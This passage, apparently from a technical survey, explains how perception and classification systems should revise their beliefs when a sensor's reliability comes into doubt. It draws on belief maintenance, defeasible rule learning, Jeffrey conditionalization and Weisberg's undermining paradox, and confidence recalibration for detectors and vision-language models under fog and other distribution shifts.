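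*Belief Maintenance in Bayesian Networks* (Ramoni, 2013) applies belief maintenance to networks of probabilities. The resulting system can work with incomplete information about how statements depend on each other, while an ordinary Bayesian network needs a lot of information before it can start. A designer can therefore replace the all-or-nothing acceptance of the classic systems with graded revision and still keep the links between beliefs and their reasons.

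### What an unreliable output is still worth

Suppose fog leaves a two-class detector right 70% of the time, whether or not there is an obstacle. An alarm is then 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, times as likely when an obstacle is present as when the path is clear. If the probability of an obstacle was 10% before the alarm, it is now 21%. Withdrawing the alarm returns the probability to 10%, as if the detector were guessing at random.

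The difference can change what the car should do. If a miss is five times as bad as a false alarm, the system should keep any detection with at least a one-in-six chance of being real. The foggy alarm meets this threshold, but withdrawing it lowers the probability to 10%, which is below the threshold. Weak outputs can also add up. Three alarms from detectors with independent errors would raise the probability from 10% to 59%, and withdrawing all three would discard substantial evidence.

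A logical system doesn't have to discard the foggy alarm entirely. Pollock's rule of discounted perception would keep it as a reason with a strength of 0.4. But the rule, like the probability calculation, depends on someone having measured the 70%.

Withdrawal is easier to defend when the detector's reliability is unknown. If the detector is right only 40% of the time, an alarm should lower the probability of an obstacle from 10% to about 7%, but a system still set to 70% reliability raises it to 21%. Tampering makes reliability even harder to estimate, because an attacker who controls the output can change how often it is right. Without a usable estimate, ignoring the output may be safer than giving it a made-up weight.

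### One cause behind several failures

Sources often fail together, and the failure can include the source that the system uses to check the others. Suppose that, in fog, a system distrusts its camera because the camera's readings conflict with the lidar's. The fog then thickens, and a self-test shows that the lidar has become unreliable too. The system retracts "camera faulty" because that conclusion depended on the lidar. If it trusts cameras by default, it then restores "camera reliable", so worsening conditions have led it to trust the camera again.

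A designer can prevent this by making both sensors depend on the assumption that the air is clear, as in the earlier example of de Kleer's labels. The designer can also require the camera to pass a check before it is restored. The first remedy works only if the designer foresees the shared cause. Fog is easy to foresee, but a gap that two networks share in their training data is much harder to notice.

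Error rules have the same weakness. In all three studies that Shakarian and colleagues review, at least some of the rules' conditions come from other models. If snow causes errors in both the detector and the model that checks it, the rule may miss the detector's errors or reject its correct labels.

Replacing yes-or-no beliefs with numbers doesn't solve this problem. Fu noted that expert systems of the time combined rule strengths as though the rules were independent, so the strengths of dependent rules needed adjusting. Similarly, the combined support of 0.92 in the camera and lidar example is too high if fog can cause both sensors to detect the same false obstacle.

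### Defeasible machine learning

Some researchers see trained models and logical retraction as well suited to each other. Madzime's *Toward a Defeasible Semantics for Symbolic Classifiers* uses the term *defeasible machine learning* for methods that learn rules that can be interpreted exactly as defaults and exceptions. The aim is to build separable reasons into the model from the start.

Suppose a model learns that an upright shape is a pedestrian, that an upright shape with wheels isn't, and that an upright shape with wheels and feet on the ground is. The last rule would cover someone pushing a bicycle. When several rules apply, the most specific one decides. Madzime and Meyer prove in *Toward Defeasible Machine Learning* that the predictions of such a rule set match the conclusions of three standard theories of default reasoning, even though those theories can disagree in other cases.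 The proof requires that whenever two rules can apply to the same object and give different labels, one is a more specific version of the other.

Madzime and Meyer extracted such rule sets from decision trees and tested them on datasets about tumours, mushrooms and bank customers. On each dataset, the rules' accuracy was within 1.3 percentage points of the best of five other methods. The rules did worst on the bank data, where 88% of customers belonged to one class. Their F1 score, averaged across the two classes, was 0.62, compared with 0.70 for a neural network.

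The proof applies only when every feature is known to be true or false. In a car, a neural network would have to detect the wheels and feet, and the reasons for its outputs would still be inseparable. A dirty lens might also leave a feature unknown, and then the proof no longer guarantees the match with the three theories.

In *PHISHREV+*, Sen, Ray and Chakrabarti (2026) extend the idea to any trained classifier by treating its predictions as initial beliefs that rules can revise. They trained four classifiers to recognise phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal personal details. The main rule changes "phishing" to "legitimate" if the page contains metadata such as a description or an author. The rule does not apply if the web address is longer than 63 characters or lacks "www", or if the page title contains the domain name.

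In the companion study *CoGReV*, Sen, Ray and Chakrabarti (2026) replaced these exceptions with a confidence limit. The metadata rule could change a prediction only if the classifier gave phishing a probability between 0.50 and 0.62. The table combines the results of all four classifiers on 2,286 test pages, for a total of 9,144 predictions.

| Study | Rule | Predictions changed | False alarms | Missed phishing pages |
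|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHISHREV+ | None | 0 | 202 | 226 |
| PHISHREV+ | Metadata alone | 460 | 143 | 627 |
| PHISHREV+ | Metadata with exceptions | 5 | 197 | 226 |
| CoGReV | None | 0 | 206 | 223 |
| CoGReV | Metadata alone | 465 | 147 | 629 |
| CoGReV | Metadata, if the classifier is unsure | 25 | 191 | 233 |

With all three exceptions, all five changes were correct, but they involved only two web pages, and the improvement was not statistically significant for any classifier. With the metadata rule alone, only 59 of the 460 changes (12.8%) were correct.

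The rule treated metadata as decisive, but metadata was much weaker evidence than the phishing prediction it overturned. In the training data, 50.7% of legitimate pages and 10.0% of phishing pages had metadata, so finding it divides the odds of phishing by about five. The classifiers' phishing predictions were right more than 20 times for every error, so by a rough calculation, the odds after finding metadata should still be about 4 to 1 in favour of phishing. In the test, they were nearly 7 to 1.

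The confidence limit reduces this problem by leaving confident predictions alone. In *CoGReV*, it raised the share of changes that were correct from about 13% to 60%. With the limit, retraction removed 15 false alarms and added 10 misses, which is worthwhile only if a miss is less than 1.5 times as bad as a false alarm. The improvement came from using the classifier's graded confidence, which simple retraction ignores.

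The first study's results also suggest that the classifiers made many of the same mistakes. Of the test pages with metadata, 136 were flagged by at least one classifier, and at least 102 of those were phishing pages. The 59 false alarms on pages with metadata therefore fell on at most 34 legitimate pages, whereas independent errors would have spread them over about 57. All four classifiers learned from the same pages and the same 87 features, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between four independent classifiers would be.

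Sen and colleagues also wrote the rules as ordinary if-else statements and got identical predictions. They think the logical version is better because it has clear priorities, is easy to extend and gives readable explanations. It also avoids retraining, though this saved little time here. The logical layer handled all 9,144 predictions in 0.3 seconds, while retraining the slowest classifier took less than 8 seconds. The time saved could be much greater for a large vision model.

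These advantages could carry over to perception, but the phishing results are weak evidence of how accurate the revisions would be. A program can measure the length of a web address exactly, whereas a car needs other models to detect fog or determine that an object is on the pavement, and those models may fail for the same reason as the detector.

The studies also tested rebutting evidence, in the form of metadata suggesting that a page is legitimate, rather than undercutting evidence such as a fogged lens. Both studies drew their training and test pages from a single dataset, so they didn't test a change of setting. An attacker could also add metadata to a phishing page, which Sen and colleagues acknowledge would weaken their main rule.

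They suggest applying the method to spam, intrusion detection and medical diagnosis, but haven't tested it on any of these. The simulated aerial images in the previous section are a closer test for perception, and error rules clearly helped only one of the six detectors there.

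## Revising a probability when its source comes into doubt

The first calculations for the obstacle example assumed that the camera's condition was known, but on the road it usually isn't. The system can treat the camera's condition as a second unknown, alongside the presence of an obstacle, and use a single alarm to update the probabilities of both. The same arithmetic withdraws the alarm when the camera comes into doubt, whereas logical retraction needs a separate step.

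### Solving for the obstacle and the camera together

There may or may not be an obstacle, and the camera may or may not be working, which gives four possible situations. The camera's state doesn't depend on whether there is an obstacle, so the starting probability of each situation is the product of two probabilities, such as 0.10 × 0.95 for an obstacle and a working camera. When the alarm comes, the system multiplies each starting probability by the chance of an alarm in that situation, then divides each result by their total so that they add up to 1.

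| Situation | Before | Chance of an alarm | Product | After the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle, camera working | 0.095 | 0.95 | 0.0903 | 0.682 |
| Clear path, camera working | 0.855 | 0.02 | 0.0171 | 0.129 |
| Obstacle, camera degraded | 0.005 | 0.50 | 0.0025 | 0.019 |
| Clear path, camera degraded | 0.045 | 0.50 | 0.0225 | 0.170 |
| Total | 1.000 | | 0.1324 | 1.000 |

The two obstacle rows now add up to 0.70. This is lower than the 0.84 for a camera known to work, because the alarm may have come from a degraded one. If the system then learns that the camera was degraded, only the two degraded rows remain possible. The obstacle row makes up 0.019/0.189 of their total, or 0.10, which is the system's starting probability. If a technician instead finds that the camera was working, only the two working rows remain, and the probability rises to 0.84.

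The degraded rows add up to 0.19, so the alarm has also raised the chance that the camera is degraded from 5% to 19%. The chance rises because a degraded camera raises an alarm half the time, while a working one does so only 11% of the time, since most paths are clear.

News about the camera is often uncertain too. If *d* is the current probability that the camera was degraded, then

$$P(\text{obstacle}\mid\text{alarm}) = 0.84\,(1-d) + 0.10\,d$$

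At *d* = 0.19, the formula gives a 70% probability of an obstacle. Suppose the monitor from the earlier section, which warns in 95% of degraded periods and 1% of normal ones, now gives a warning. The odds of degradation rise by a factor of 95, which raises *d* to 0.96, and the probability of an obstacle falls to 13%. It stays slightly above 10% because the warning may be false. The formula works for any new evidence that depends only on the camera's state. A radar reading would need a fuller calculation because it also gives evidence about the road.

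The same method corrects beliefs based on the absence of an alarm. If the camera raises no alarm, the probability of an obstacle falls from 10% to 0.8%. If the camera then turns out to have been degraded, the probability returns to 10%.

The method also prevents the system from treating two alarms from the same doubtful camera as independent evidence. An alarm is about 21 times as likely when there is an obstacle as when the path is clear, averaged over the camera's two possible states. A system that multiplied the odds by 21 for each of two alarms would put the probability of an obstacle at 98%. The correct figure is 88%, because both alarms came from the same camera, and if it was degraded, neither is evidence of an obstacle. Even the 88% figure assumes that the camera's errors in the two frames are independent given its state.

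### Jeffrey conditionalization and rigidity

All of these calculations start from a definite fact, such as "the camera raised an alarm". The system becomes certain of that fact and sets every other probability to its old value given the fact, which is called *conditionalization*. But some evidence can't be put as a statement that anyone could be certain of. Gallow, in *How to Learn from Theory-Dependent Evidence; or Commutativity and Holism*, describes a case that interested the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, in which someone glimpses a patch of colour in poor light and comes to think it twice as likely to be green as blue.

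Jeffrey's rule, published in 1965, covers such cases. It starts from a *partition*, a set of possibilities $E_1, E_2, \dots$ of which exactly one is true. The experience directly changes their probabilities to $p_1, p_2, \dots$, and every other probability follows:

$$P_{\text{new}}(A)=\sum_i P_{\text{old}}(A\mid E_i)\,p_i$$

Suppose a glance at the road raises the probability of an obstacle from 0.10 to 0.70. The van ahead brakes with probability 0.8 if there is an obstacle and 0.1 if there isn't. The probability that it brakes then rises from 0.17 to 0.59 (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1). Ordinary conditionalization is the special case of this update in which one possibility gets a probability of 1.

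The figures of 0.8 and 0.1 stayed the same throughout. This property is *rigidity*:

$$P_{\text{new}}(A\mid E_i)=P_{\text{old}}(A\mid E_i)$$

Rigidity makes sense for the van, because a glance at the road gives no reason to change one's view of how vans respond to obstacles. But rigidity also preserves independence. If *A* was independent of the partition beforehand, every $P_{\text{old}}(A\mid E_i)$ equals $P_{\text{old}}(A)$. The new probability of *A* is a weighted average of these equal values, so it stays the same whatever the weights, and *A* remains independent of the partition.

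### Weisberg's argument

In 2009 the philosopher Jonathan Weisberg argued that this feature prevents Jeffrey's rule from handling undercutting evidence, which he and his critics call "undermining". Huber (2014), in *For True Conditionalizers Weisberg's Paradox is a False Alarm*, presents the argument through Sophia, who looks at a sock that appears red. It has four premises:

- *Narrow effect:* looking at the sock raises Sophia's probability that it is red from 0.1 to 0.9 and has no other direct effect on her beliefs.
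- *Jeffrey's rule:* her other probabilities follow from that change by Jeffrey conditionalization.
- *Independence:* before she looks, the probability that the sock is red is the same whether or not the light makes every sock look red.
- *Later doubt:* if she then learns that the light does make every sock look red, her probability that the sock is red should return to 0.1.

The premises can't all be true, though each looks reasonable. *Narrow effect* makes "red" and "not red" the partition. *Independence* makes the light irrelevant to that partition beforehand, and rigidity keeps it irrelevant afterwards. So when Sophia learns about the light, her probability stays at 0.9, which contradicts *Later doubt*.

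The same mistake can occur in a perception system. Suppose one program correctly calculates that the probability of an obstacle is 0.70 but passes only that number to a second program, which applies Jeffrey's rule to the partition into "obstacle" and "clear path".

| Situation | After conditionalizing on the alarm | After changing only the obstacle's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacle, camera working | 0.682 | 0.666 |
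| Clear path, camera working | 0.129 | 0.284 |
| Obstacle, camera degraded | 0.019 | 0.035 |
| Clear path, camera degraded | 0.170 | 0.015 |
| Obstacle, once the system learns of the degradation | 0.10 | 0.70 |

Both methods put the probability of an obstacle at 0.70 before the camera is known to be degraded. The second method leaves the chance of degradation at 5% and divides it in the wrong proportions between the cases with and without an obstacle, so the probability of an obstacle stays at 0.70 after we learn that the camera was degraded.

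The obvious repair is for Sophia to conditionalize on "the sock looks red", just as the first program conditionalizes on "the camera raised an alarm". Gallow agrees that this handles the trick light but thinks the same problem can recur. Sophia might later learn that someone had given her a drug that made her a bad judge of how things look to her. That would cast doubt on "the sock looks red" too, and retreating to "it appears to look red" would face the same objection.

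In a car, the equivalent would be learning that an intruder could have written the alarm into the log. An engineer can add the log's integrity as a third unknown and stop adding unknowns once the remaining doubt is too small to affect any decision. That is enough to build a working system, but it doesn't answer Weisberg's argument, which applies to any starting statement for the updating that later evidence could undercut.

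### Which premise to give up

Huber rejects *Later doubt* if the other three premises hold. If the experience changed only Sophia's probability that the sock is red, she has no new belief about what caused the change. We know that she looked at a sock, but as far as she can tell, the cause might have been testimony, clairvoyance or a lapse of rationality, so news about the light gives her no reason to reconsider. If she knows that her eyesight was involved, *Narrow effect* or *Independence* must be false, and Jeffrey's rule causes no problem.

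This applies to the second program above. It received 0.70 with no indication that a camera was involved, so it could not connect that number with a fogged lens. Its response was reasonable given the message, which should have included the source.

Wagner (2011), in *Is conditioning really incompatible with holism?*, objects to how the argument uses *Jeffrey's rule*. The rule requires rigidity, which Wagner argues clearly fails for the partition Weisberg chose. It also fails for the corresponding partition in the obstacle example. If the path is clear, the chance that the camera is degraded is 5% before the alarm and 57% after it, the figure calculated earlier for a single false alarm. Rigidity requires this probability to stay fixed, so "obstacle" and "clear path" are the wrong partition for this evidence.

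Lange (2024), in *Jeffrey Conditionalization Permits Undermining*, also defends the rule by changing the partition, arguing that it has to capture the direct impact of the evidence. Lange rejects *Narrow effect* because "red" and "not red" leave out part of that impact.

Miller (2016), in *Updating, undermining, and perceptual learning*, describes a better partition using the example of a man who sees a bicycle that looks green, but whose colleague may have put a colour-distorting drug in his coffee. The partition should contain all four combinations of whether the bicycle is green and whether the man is drugged. Suppose each combination starts with a probability of 0.25. After he sees the bicycle, "green and sober" rises to 0.45, "not green and sober" falls to 0.05, and the two drugged combinations stay at 0.25 each. The probability that the bicycle is green is now 0.70, and the probability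 that he is drugged is still 0.50. If he then learns that he was drugged, only the two drugged combinations remain, and the probability of green returns to 0.50.

Rigidity still holds in this version, but only for the four combinations. The experience can change how "green" and "drugged" relate to each other, because the partition is defined by both. Miller points out that Jeffrey had already proposed building partitions from combinations to handle experiences that affect several beliefs at once.

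Lisa Cassell argues in reply that in cases like Sophia's we have to attribute *higher-order* beliefs to people, meaning beliefs about their own beliefs, and that the conflict with rigidity disappears once we do. Her reply keeps *Jeffrey's rule* and reinterprets the story that *Narrow effect* describes. In a perception system, the nearest equivalent of a higher-order belief is a record that the obstacle belief came from the camera.

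### Gallow's holistic rule

Gallow keeps *Independence* and *Later doubt* and replaces *Jeffrey's rule*. On his account, an experience doesn't simply provide the evidence "it is red". What it provides depends on which background theory is true. If the light is normal, the evidence is that the object is red, and if the light is a trick light, there is no evidence about its colour. The rule works out the right response under each theory and averages the results:

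$$P_{\text{new}}(A)=\sum_i P_{\text{old}}(A\mid T_i \wedge E_i)\,P_{\text{old}}(T_i)$$

Here $T_i$ is a background theory and $E_i$ is the evidence that the experience provides if the theory is true. In Gallow's example, Sabeen is 90% sure that the light is normal and thinks that a cube is equally likely to be red or green. When the cube looks red, her probability that it is red rises to 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95. When she discovers that the light is a trick light, that probability returns to 0.5.

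Gallow shows why Sabeen should not take the simpler route of conditionalizing on "if the light is normal, the cube is red". Doing so rules out a green cube in normal light, which raises the chance of a trick light from 10% to about 18%. Yet Sabeen had no reason to think that the trick light would make the cube look red rather than green, so how the cube looks is no evidence about the light. The chance of a trick light would rise in the same way if the cube looked green. A bookmaker who knew this could sell her a bet that pays $110 if the light is normal for $99, then buy it back for $90 after she looked, whichever colour she saw.

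In the obstacle example, by contrast, the chance of degradation should rise after an alarm, because a degraded camera raises alarms more often than a working one. The first version of Gallow's rule doesn't allow this, because it never changes the probabilities of the background theories. If the evidence is the alarm itself, whatever the camera's state, the rule keeps the chance of degradation at 5% and puts the probability of an obstacle at 0.80 instead of 0.70.

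Gallow's extended rule corrects this by multiplying each theory's probability by a factor that reflects how well the theory predicted the evidence on which the theories agree. An alarm is 3.8 times as likely (0.50/0.132) with a degraded camera as it is overall, so the probability that the camera is degraded rises from 5% to 19%. The probability of an obstacle is then 0.70, as in the first table.

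Huber argues that both versions are special cases of Jeffrey's rule, with a partition built from combinations of theories and evidence. Miller (2019), in *Holistic Conditionalization and Underminable Perceptual Learning*, agrees and proves that the holistic rule is rigid. Gallow had presented his rule as going beyond Jeffrey's, but if Huber and Miller are right, it succeeds in the same way as Miller's own proposal, by including the possible sources of doubt in the partition.

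### What remains in dispute

The narrow question of consistency is nearly settled. Jeffrey's rule can accommodate undercutting evidence if the partition includes it, and Miller (2016) reports that Weisberg himself accepts that such "richer inputs" give the right results.

Weisberg objects to how the inputs to Miller's rule arise. An update rule should take old beliefs and new evidence and produce new beliefs. On Miller's proposal, someone has to use the experience and background knowledge of optics to assign a probability to every combination before applying the rule, and Weisberg complains that the rule was supposed to do this work.

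Miller answers that Jeffrey's rule never turned experiences into probabilities; it has always needed probabilities as inputs. If a ball looks red, round, dirty, punctured and three feet to the left of a tree, Jeffrey's method requires probabilities for 32 combinations of those features and their opposites. It isn't plausible that the experience alone supplies them all. Miller still concedes that his proposal reduces what the theory explains. In the 2019 paper, he also acknowledges a case for thinking that the holistic rules leave less unexplained, since they calculate the weights that Jeffrey's rule has to be given.

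With a sensor model for the camera, the alarm rates in the first table and the starting probabilities determine all four final probabilities, without any appeal to intuition. Weisberg's objection is much stronger against a system that receives only a score from a neural network and has no model of how the network behaves in fog. Such a system can take 0.70 as an input, but it has no principled way to divide that probability between the case where the camera is working and the case where it is degraded.

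Philosophers also disagree about when Jeffrey's rule applies. Jeffrey regarded rigidity as a condition to check before using the rule. Weisberg replies that the rule would then hardly ever apply, because almost anything we perceive is open to later doubt. Leitgeb and Pettigrew (2010), in *An Objective Justification of Bayesianism II*, support Jeffrey's view. They find that Jeffrey's rule violates the aim of making one's probabilities as accurate as possible unless rigidity is assumed, and that without rigidity this aim leads to a different rule.

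Trpin (2020), in *Jeffrey conditionalization*, shows that even when rigidity holds, some sequences of uncertain observations, none of them misleading, foreseeably leave a person who follows Jeffrey's rule almost certain of a false hypothesis. A designer who applies the rule to a stream of detector scores therefore needs to test the whole sequence of updates as well as each step.

### What the system has to keep

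Whichever philosopher is right, a program needs to store more than a probability to revise it correctly when its source comes into doubt. Suppose two cars each put the probability of an obstacle at 0.70. The first relied on its camera's alarm. The second didn't use its camera and relied instead on a lidar reading that is 21 times as likely when there is an obstacle as when the path is clear. Both cars then learn that their cameras were degraded. The first should lower its probability to 0.10, and the second should stay at 0.70. A program that has kept only the 0.70 must treat the two cars alike, so it will be wrong about at least one of them. No update rule can fix this, because the program no longer has the information that distinguishes the cars.

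Storing the chance of degradation next to the fused probability isn't enough to revise it either. Miller (2016) notes that the probabilities of two statements often don't determine the probability that both are true. If "red" has a probability of 0.7 and "round" has 0.9, "red and round" can have any probability from 0.6 to 0.7. If an obstacle has a probability of 0.70 and camera degradation has 0.19, the probability of both can be anything from 0 to 0.19. Once the system learns that the camera was degraded, the probability of an obstacle could therefore be anything from 0 to 1.

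The system needs to record how the probability of each object depends on the camera's state. For one obstacle and one camera, the four-row table is enough. Suppose the same camera sees 50 objects, and the objects are independent once the camera's state is fixed. The system can then store two probabilities for each object, one for a working camera and one for a degraded camera, plus a single probability of degradation, which makes 101 numbers instead of 50. When a new output arrives, the system updates both probabilities for each object and checks which camera state predicted the output better. The switching filter of Mustaev and colleagues, described earlier, uses the same idea when it runs several models of a sensor at once.

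Each possible fault doubles the number of combinations, as each of de Kleer's assumptions did, and every object needs a probability for each combination. Designers can reduce the number of combinations by modelling only the faults that noticeably change a sensor's error rates, or by grouping faults that have similar effects.

A stored table also covers only the faults its designer included. Suppose the system later learns that the camera was facing the low sun of the earlier example, which made an alarm weak evidence of a clear path. The four-row table covers normal operation and full degradation, but not glare. A system that kept the alarm and the starting probability of 10% can redo the calculation with the error rates for glare.

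Gallow describes two ways to manage beliefs that correspond to this choice. A person can keep only their current probabilities and discard the evidence after using it, or keep their initial probabilities and all the evidence and recalculate when needed. With ordinary conditionalization, both give the same answer as long as no evidence is lost. With the holistic rule, the first approach can give different answers depending on the order of the evidence, and Gallow recommends the second. Another reason to use the second approach in a perception system is that the system's model of the camera may improve after the camera has issued an output.

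The record should contain the camera's output, such as "alarm", as well as the probability calculated from it, so that the probability can be corrected later. The 0.70 depends on the assumption that 10% of paths have obstacles. If the system was actually on a road where only 1% do, the same alarm from the same camera gives a probability of about 18%. Miller (2019) discusses a rule by Hartry Field with a similar purpose, in which the input measures the strength of the evidence separately from the person's prior beliefs.

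Each output also needs a timestamp, because a camera's state can change. If the lens fogged at 10:02, learning this should change what the system infers from the alarm at 10:03 but hardly change what it infers from the one at 9:30. With a provenance record and a model of how long fog usually lasts, the system can treat the two alarms differently even when it doesn't know exactly when the fog began.

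## Recalibrating confidence when conditions change

The calculation in the previous section used known alarm rates for each state of the camera. When the system has only a network's score, such as 0.91 for "pedestrian", that score may match observed frequencies only in the conditions where the network's developers checked it. Recalibration changes the mapping from scores to probabilities without changing the network. This takes much less work than retraining, but someone still has to find out how often outputs with a given score are correct in the new conditions.

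### Measuring calibration error

The usual measure is the *expected calibration error*. It groups outputs into bins by confidence and compares each bin's average confidence with the share of its outputs that are correct:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b-\text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of outputs in bin *b* and *N* is the total. Suppose one bin has 60 outputs with an average confidence of 0.9, and 75% of them are correct. The only other bin has 40 outputs with an average confidence of 0.6, and 55% of them are correct. The calibration error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11.

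For object detectors, *Query2Uncertainty* (Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of calibration error that replaces accuracy with precision. Objects that the detector missed have no score, so they don't enter the calculation. A detector that misses half of all pedestrians in fog can therefore still have a calibration error of zero.

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) also points out that a model can have a low calibration error without being informative. In the obstacle example, a program that ignores the camera and always reports a 10% chance of an obstacle is perfectly calibrated. The *Brier score* separates this program from a useful one. It is the average squared difference between each probability and the outcome (1 for an obstacle, 0 for a clear path), and lower scores are better. The constant 10% scores 0.09, while the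 probabilities that Bayes' rule gives for the working camera's alarms and silences score 0.02.

### Two ways to correct the scores

*Temperature scaling* divides the network's raw outputs by a single number, *T*, before converting them into probabilities. With two classes, the raw output *z* is the logarithm of the odds, so

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z/T}}$$

Setting the temperature *T* to 2 replaces the odds with their square root. A score of 0.9 (odds of 9 to 1) becomes 0.75 (odds of 3 to 1), and 0.99 becomes 0.91, while 0.5 stays the same. Engineers choose the *T* that makes the right answers in a labelled calibration set most probable. A value above 1 corrects for overconfidence and a value below 1 for underconfidence.

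*Isotonic regression* fits a step function instead of a smooth curve, and its only constraint is that a higher score never gets a lower probability. Suppose 60% of the outputs scored about 0.7 are correct, but only 50% of those scored about 0.8. The method merges the two groups and, if they are the same size, assigns both a probability of 55%. It can correct distortions of many shapes, but it needs more data than temperature scaling, which estimates only one number.

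If a true detection and a false one both have a score of 0.9, either method gives them the same new probability, so recalibration can't be used to distinguish them.

Temperature scaling can greatly reduce calibration error on familiar data. *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) reports that it lowered one image classifier's error from 4.16% to 1.14%.

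### What happens outside the calibration data

Ovadia and colleagues found in 2019 that this success doesn't carry over to changed conditions. They calibrated image classifiers on normal images, then tested them on images with 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, at five strengths. On a standard set of small photographs, the median calibration error across the distortions was 0.127 without correction and 0.049 with temperature scaling. But for the worst quarter of distortions, the error with temperature scaling was at least 0.180. Averaging the predictions of ten separately trained networks reduced that figure to 0.110. On a dataset of online advertisements, temperature scaling raised the median error from 0.097 to 0.113.

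Newer models have the same problem. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested 16 pretrained networks on satellite and aerial images. They fitted each temperature on 400 clear images per dataset and then added simulated cloud. At the middle of five cloud levels, average accuracy fell from 84% to 34%. For the networks pretrained on satellite or aerial images, temperature scaling barely changed the calibration error at that level, which was 0.400 before scaling and 0.403 after. Replacing the final layer with one based on a Gaussian process roughly halved the error under severe cloud but tripled it on clear images.

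Lehmann and colleagues also tried discarding the least confident 10% of outputs. This improved the accuracy of the rest in clear conditions, but the gain shrank to about zero as corruption increased, because the networks were confident in many of their wrong answers. A system that retracts only low-confidence outputs would therefore keep many of the errors that most need removing.

The simulated cloud could exaggerate the problem, but *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) reports related difficulties with natural changes, such as a different hospital scanner or region, in a study of 420 models trained for eight tasks. For single models, adding a few unrelated photographs of textures to the calibration set worked best. This improved calibration in the changed conditions but sometimes made it substantially worse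 in familiar ones. Newer methods designed for changed conditions were not reliably better than simple ones.

Beemelmanns and colleagues ran a closer test for driving, using one 3D object detector with six cameras and another with lidar. They fitted the calibrators on normal driving data and tested them both on similar data and on ten kinds of simulated corruption at three strengths. These are the resulting calibration errors, in per cent:

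| Calibration | Camera, normal | Camera, corrupted | Lidar, normal | Lidar, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6 | 13.0 | 15.5 | 22.5 |
| Isotonic, one curve for all classes | 7.5 | 12.0 | 9.9 | 15.7 |
| Isotonic, one curve per class | 3.0 | 7.4 | 1.9 | 7.1 |
| One curve per class, adjusted for unfamiliar objects | 3.0 | 7.2 | 1.8 | 6.9 |

Beemelmanns and colleagues write that the standard calibrators performed close to the uncalibrated model under corruption. That matches the camera's results when all classes shared one calibration curve, but separate curves for each class removed over 40% of the camera's error and over two-thirds of the lidar's. The remaining error was still more than double its normal level for the camera and almost four times its normal level for the lidar.

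Their own method, shown in the last row, adjusts the confidence according to how closely the network's internal description of an object resembles those of correctly detected objects in the training data. The adjustment helped little under corruption. It helped more when they trained and calibrated the camera detector in Boston and tested it in Singapore, where it reduced the error from 5.1% to 3.6%.

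Calibration also depends on the type of detector. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) finds that the calibration of lightweight one-stage detectors varied less across weather conditions than that of two-stage and transformer-based ones. But good calibration does not recover information lost to the weather. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* reports that isotonic regression improved a detector's confidence scores on foggy street scenes, but the fog still made the detector worse at locating objects.

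### Vision-language models

An engineer calibrating a vision-language model, which answers questions about images in words, first has to decide which measure of confidence to calibrate. The model assigns an internal probability to each piece of text it produces, and it can also generate a description of its confidence when prompted.

A model's internal probability can be useless for telling correct answers from wrong ones. In *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026), the open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B had an average confidence of 0.999 on 2,000 questions about photographs, with every answer in the top confidence bin, but only 55.6% of its answers were correct. Recalibration could remove the calibration error by lowering every score to 0.556, but identical scores would not show which answers were correct. The same mapping would also set confidence far too low on the study's other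 dataset, where the model was similarly confident and 91.1% of its answers were correct. According to the study, its way of combining probabilities over short answers may have caused part of this effect.

Other models give more useful internal probabilities. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) tested two models on degraded images. In the best case, a randomly chosen correct answer had a higher internal probability than a randomly chosen wrong one 99% of the time. The confidence the same model stated in words detected errors no better than chance. A system that may need to recalibrate such a model later should therefore log the internal probabilities, which is possible only if the provider makes them available.

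Training can improve the confidence that models state. Xiao, Xu and Gan (2026), in *VL-Calibration*, train models to state their confidence in what they saw separately from their confidence in how they reasoned. In principle, low visual confidence could then be a reason to doubt the camera image. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) questions whether the trained model's visual confidence depends on its own account of the image. In its test, varying parts of that account or the reasoning after it left visual confidence nearly the same in 64% to 73% of cases before the training and in 70% to 79% after it. So the training may improve calibration on average without tying visual confidence more closely to what the model reports seeing.

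### Correcting for changed class frequencies

Most recalibration needs labelled outputs from the new conditions, which a car entering fog doesn't have. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of detectors used outside their training conditions, notes that temperature scaling assumes a calibration set from the same conditions. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) indicates how much the missing labels could help. For a digit-reading network applied to a new dataset, class-wise calibration error was 5.41% without correction, 5.18% with temperature scaling and 1.66% with a method designed for such changes. A reference calibration that used the correct answers, called an oracle, reached 0.16%.

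If only the frequencies of the classes have changed, a simple formula can correct the scores without any new labels. Suppose half the scenes in a detector's training data contained an obstacle, and its scores were well calibrated on that data. The car now drives where only 5% of scenes do. Let π be the old share of scenes with an obstacle and π′ the new one. The system divides the odds by the old prior odds and multiplies them by the new ones:

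$$\frac{p'}{1-p'}=\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}$$

A score of 0.9 corresponds to odds of 9 to 1. The old prior odds were 1 to 1, and the new ones are 1 to 19. The corrected odds are therefore 9 to 19, a probability of 0.32. With more than two classes, the system multiplies each class's probability by the ratio of its new frequency to its old one, then rescales the results so they add to 1.

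The formula assumes *label shift*, which *Not all distributional shifts are equal* (2024) describes as a setting in which the frequencies of the labels change but the distribution of inputs for each label doesn't. A score of 0.9 is then still nine times as likely for an obstacle as for a clear path, and only the frequency of obstacles changes.

Fog breaks the assumption because it changes the images. Suppose scores of about 0.9 used to occur for 18% of obstacles and 2% of clear paths, but in fog they occur for 12% and 6%. The likelihood ratio falls from 9 to 2. If 5% of scenes contain obstacles, the correct probability of an obstacle given such a score is now about 0.10, but the formula still gives 0.32.

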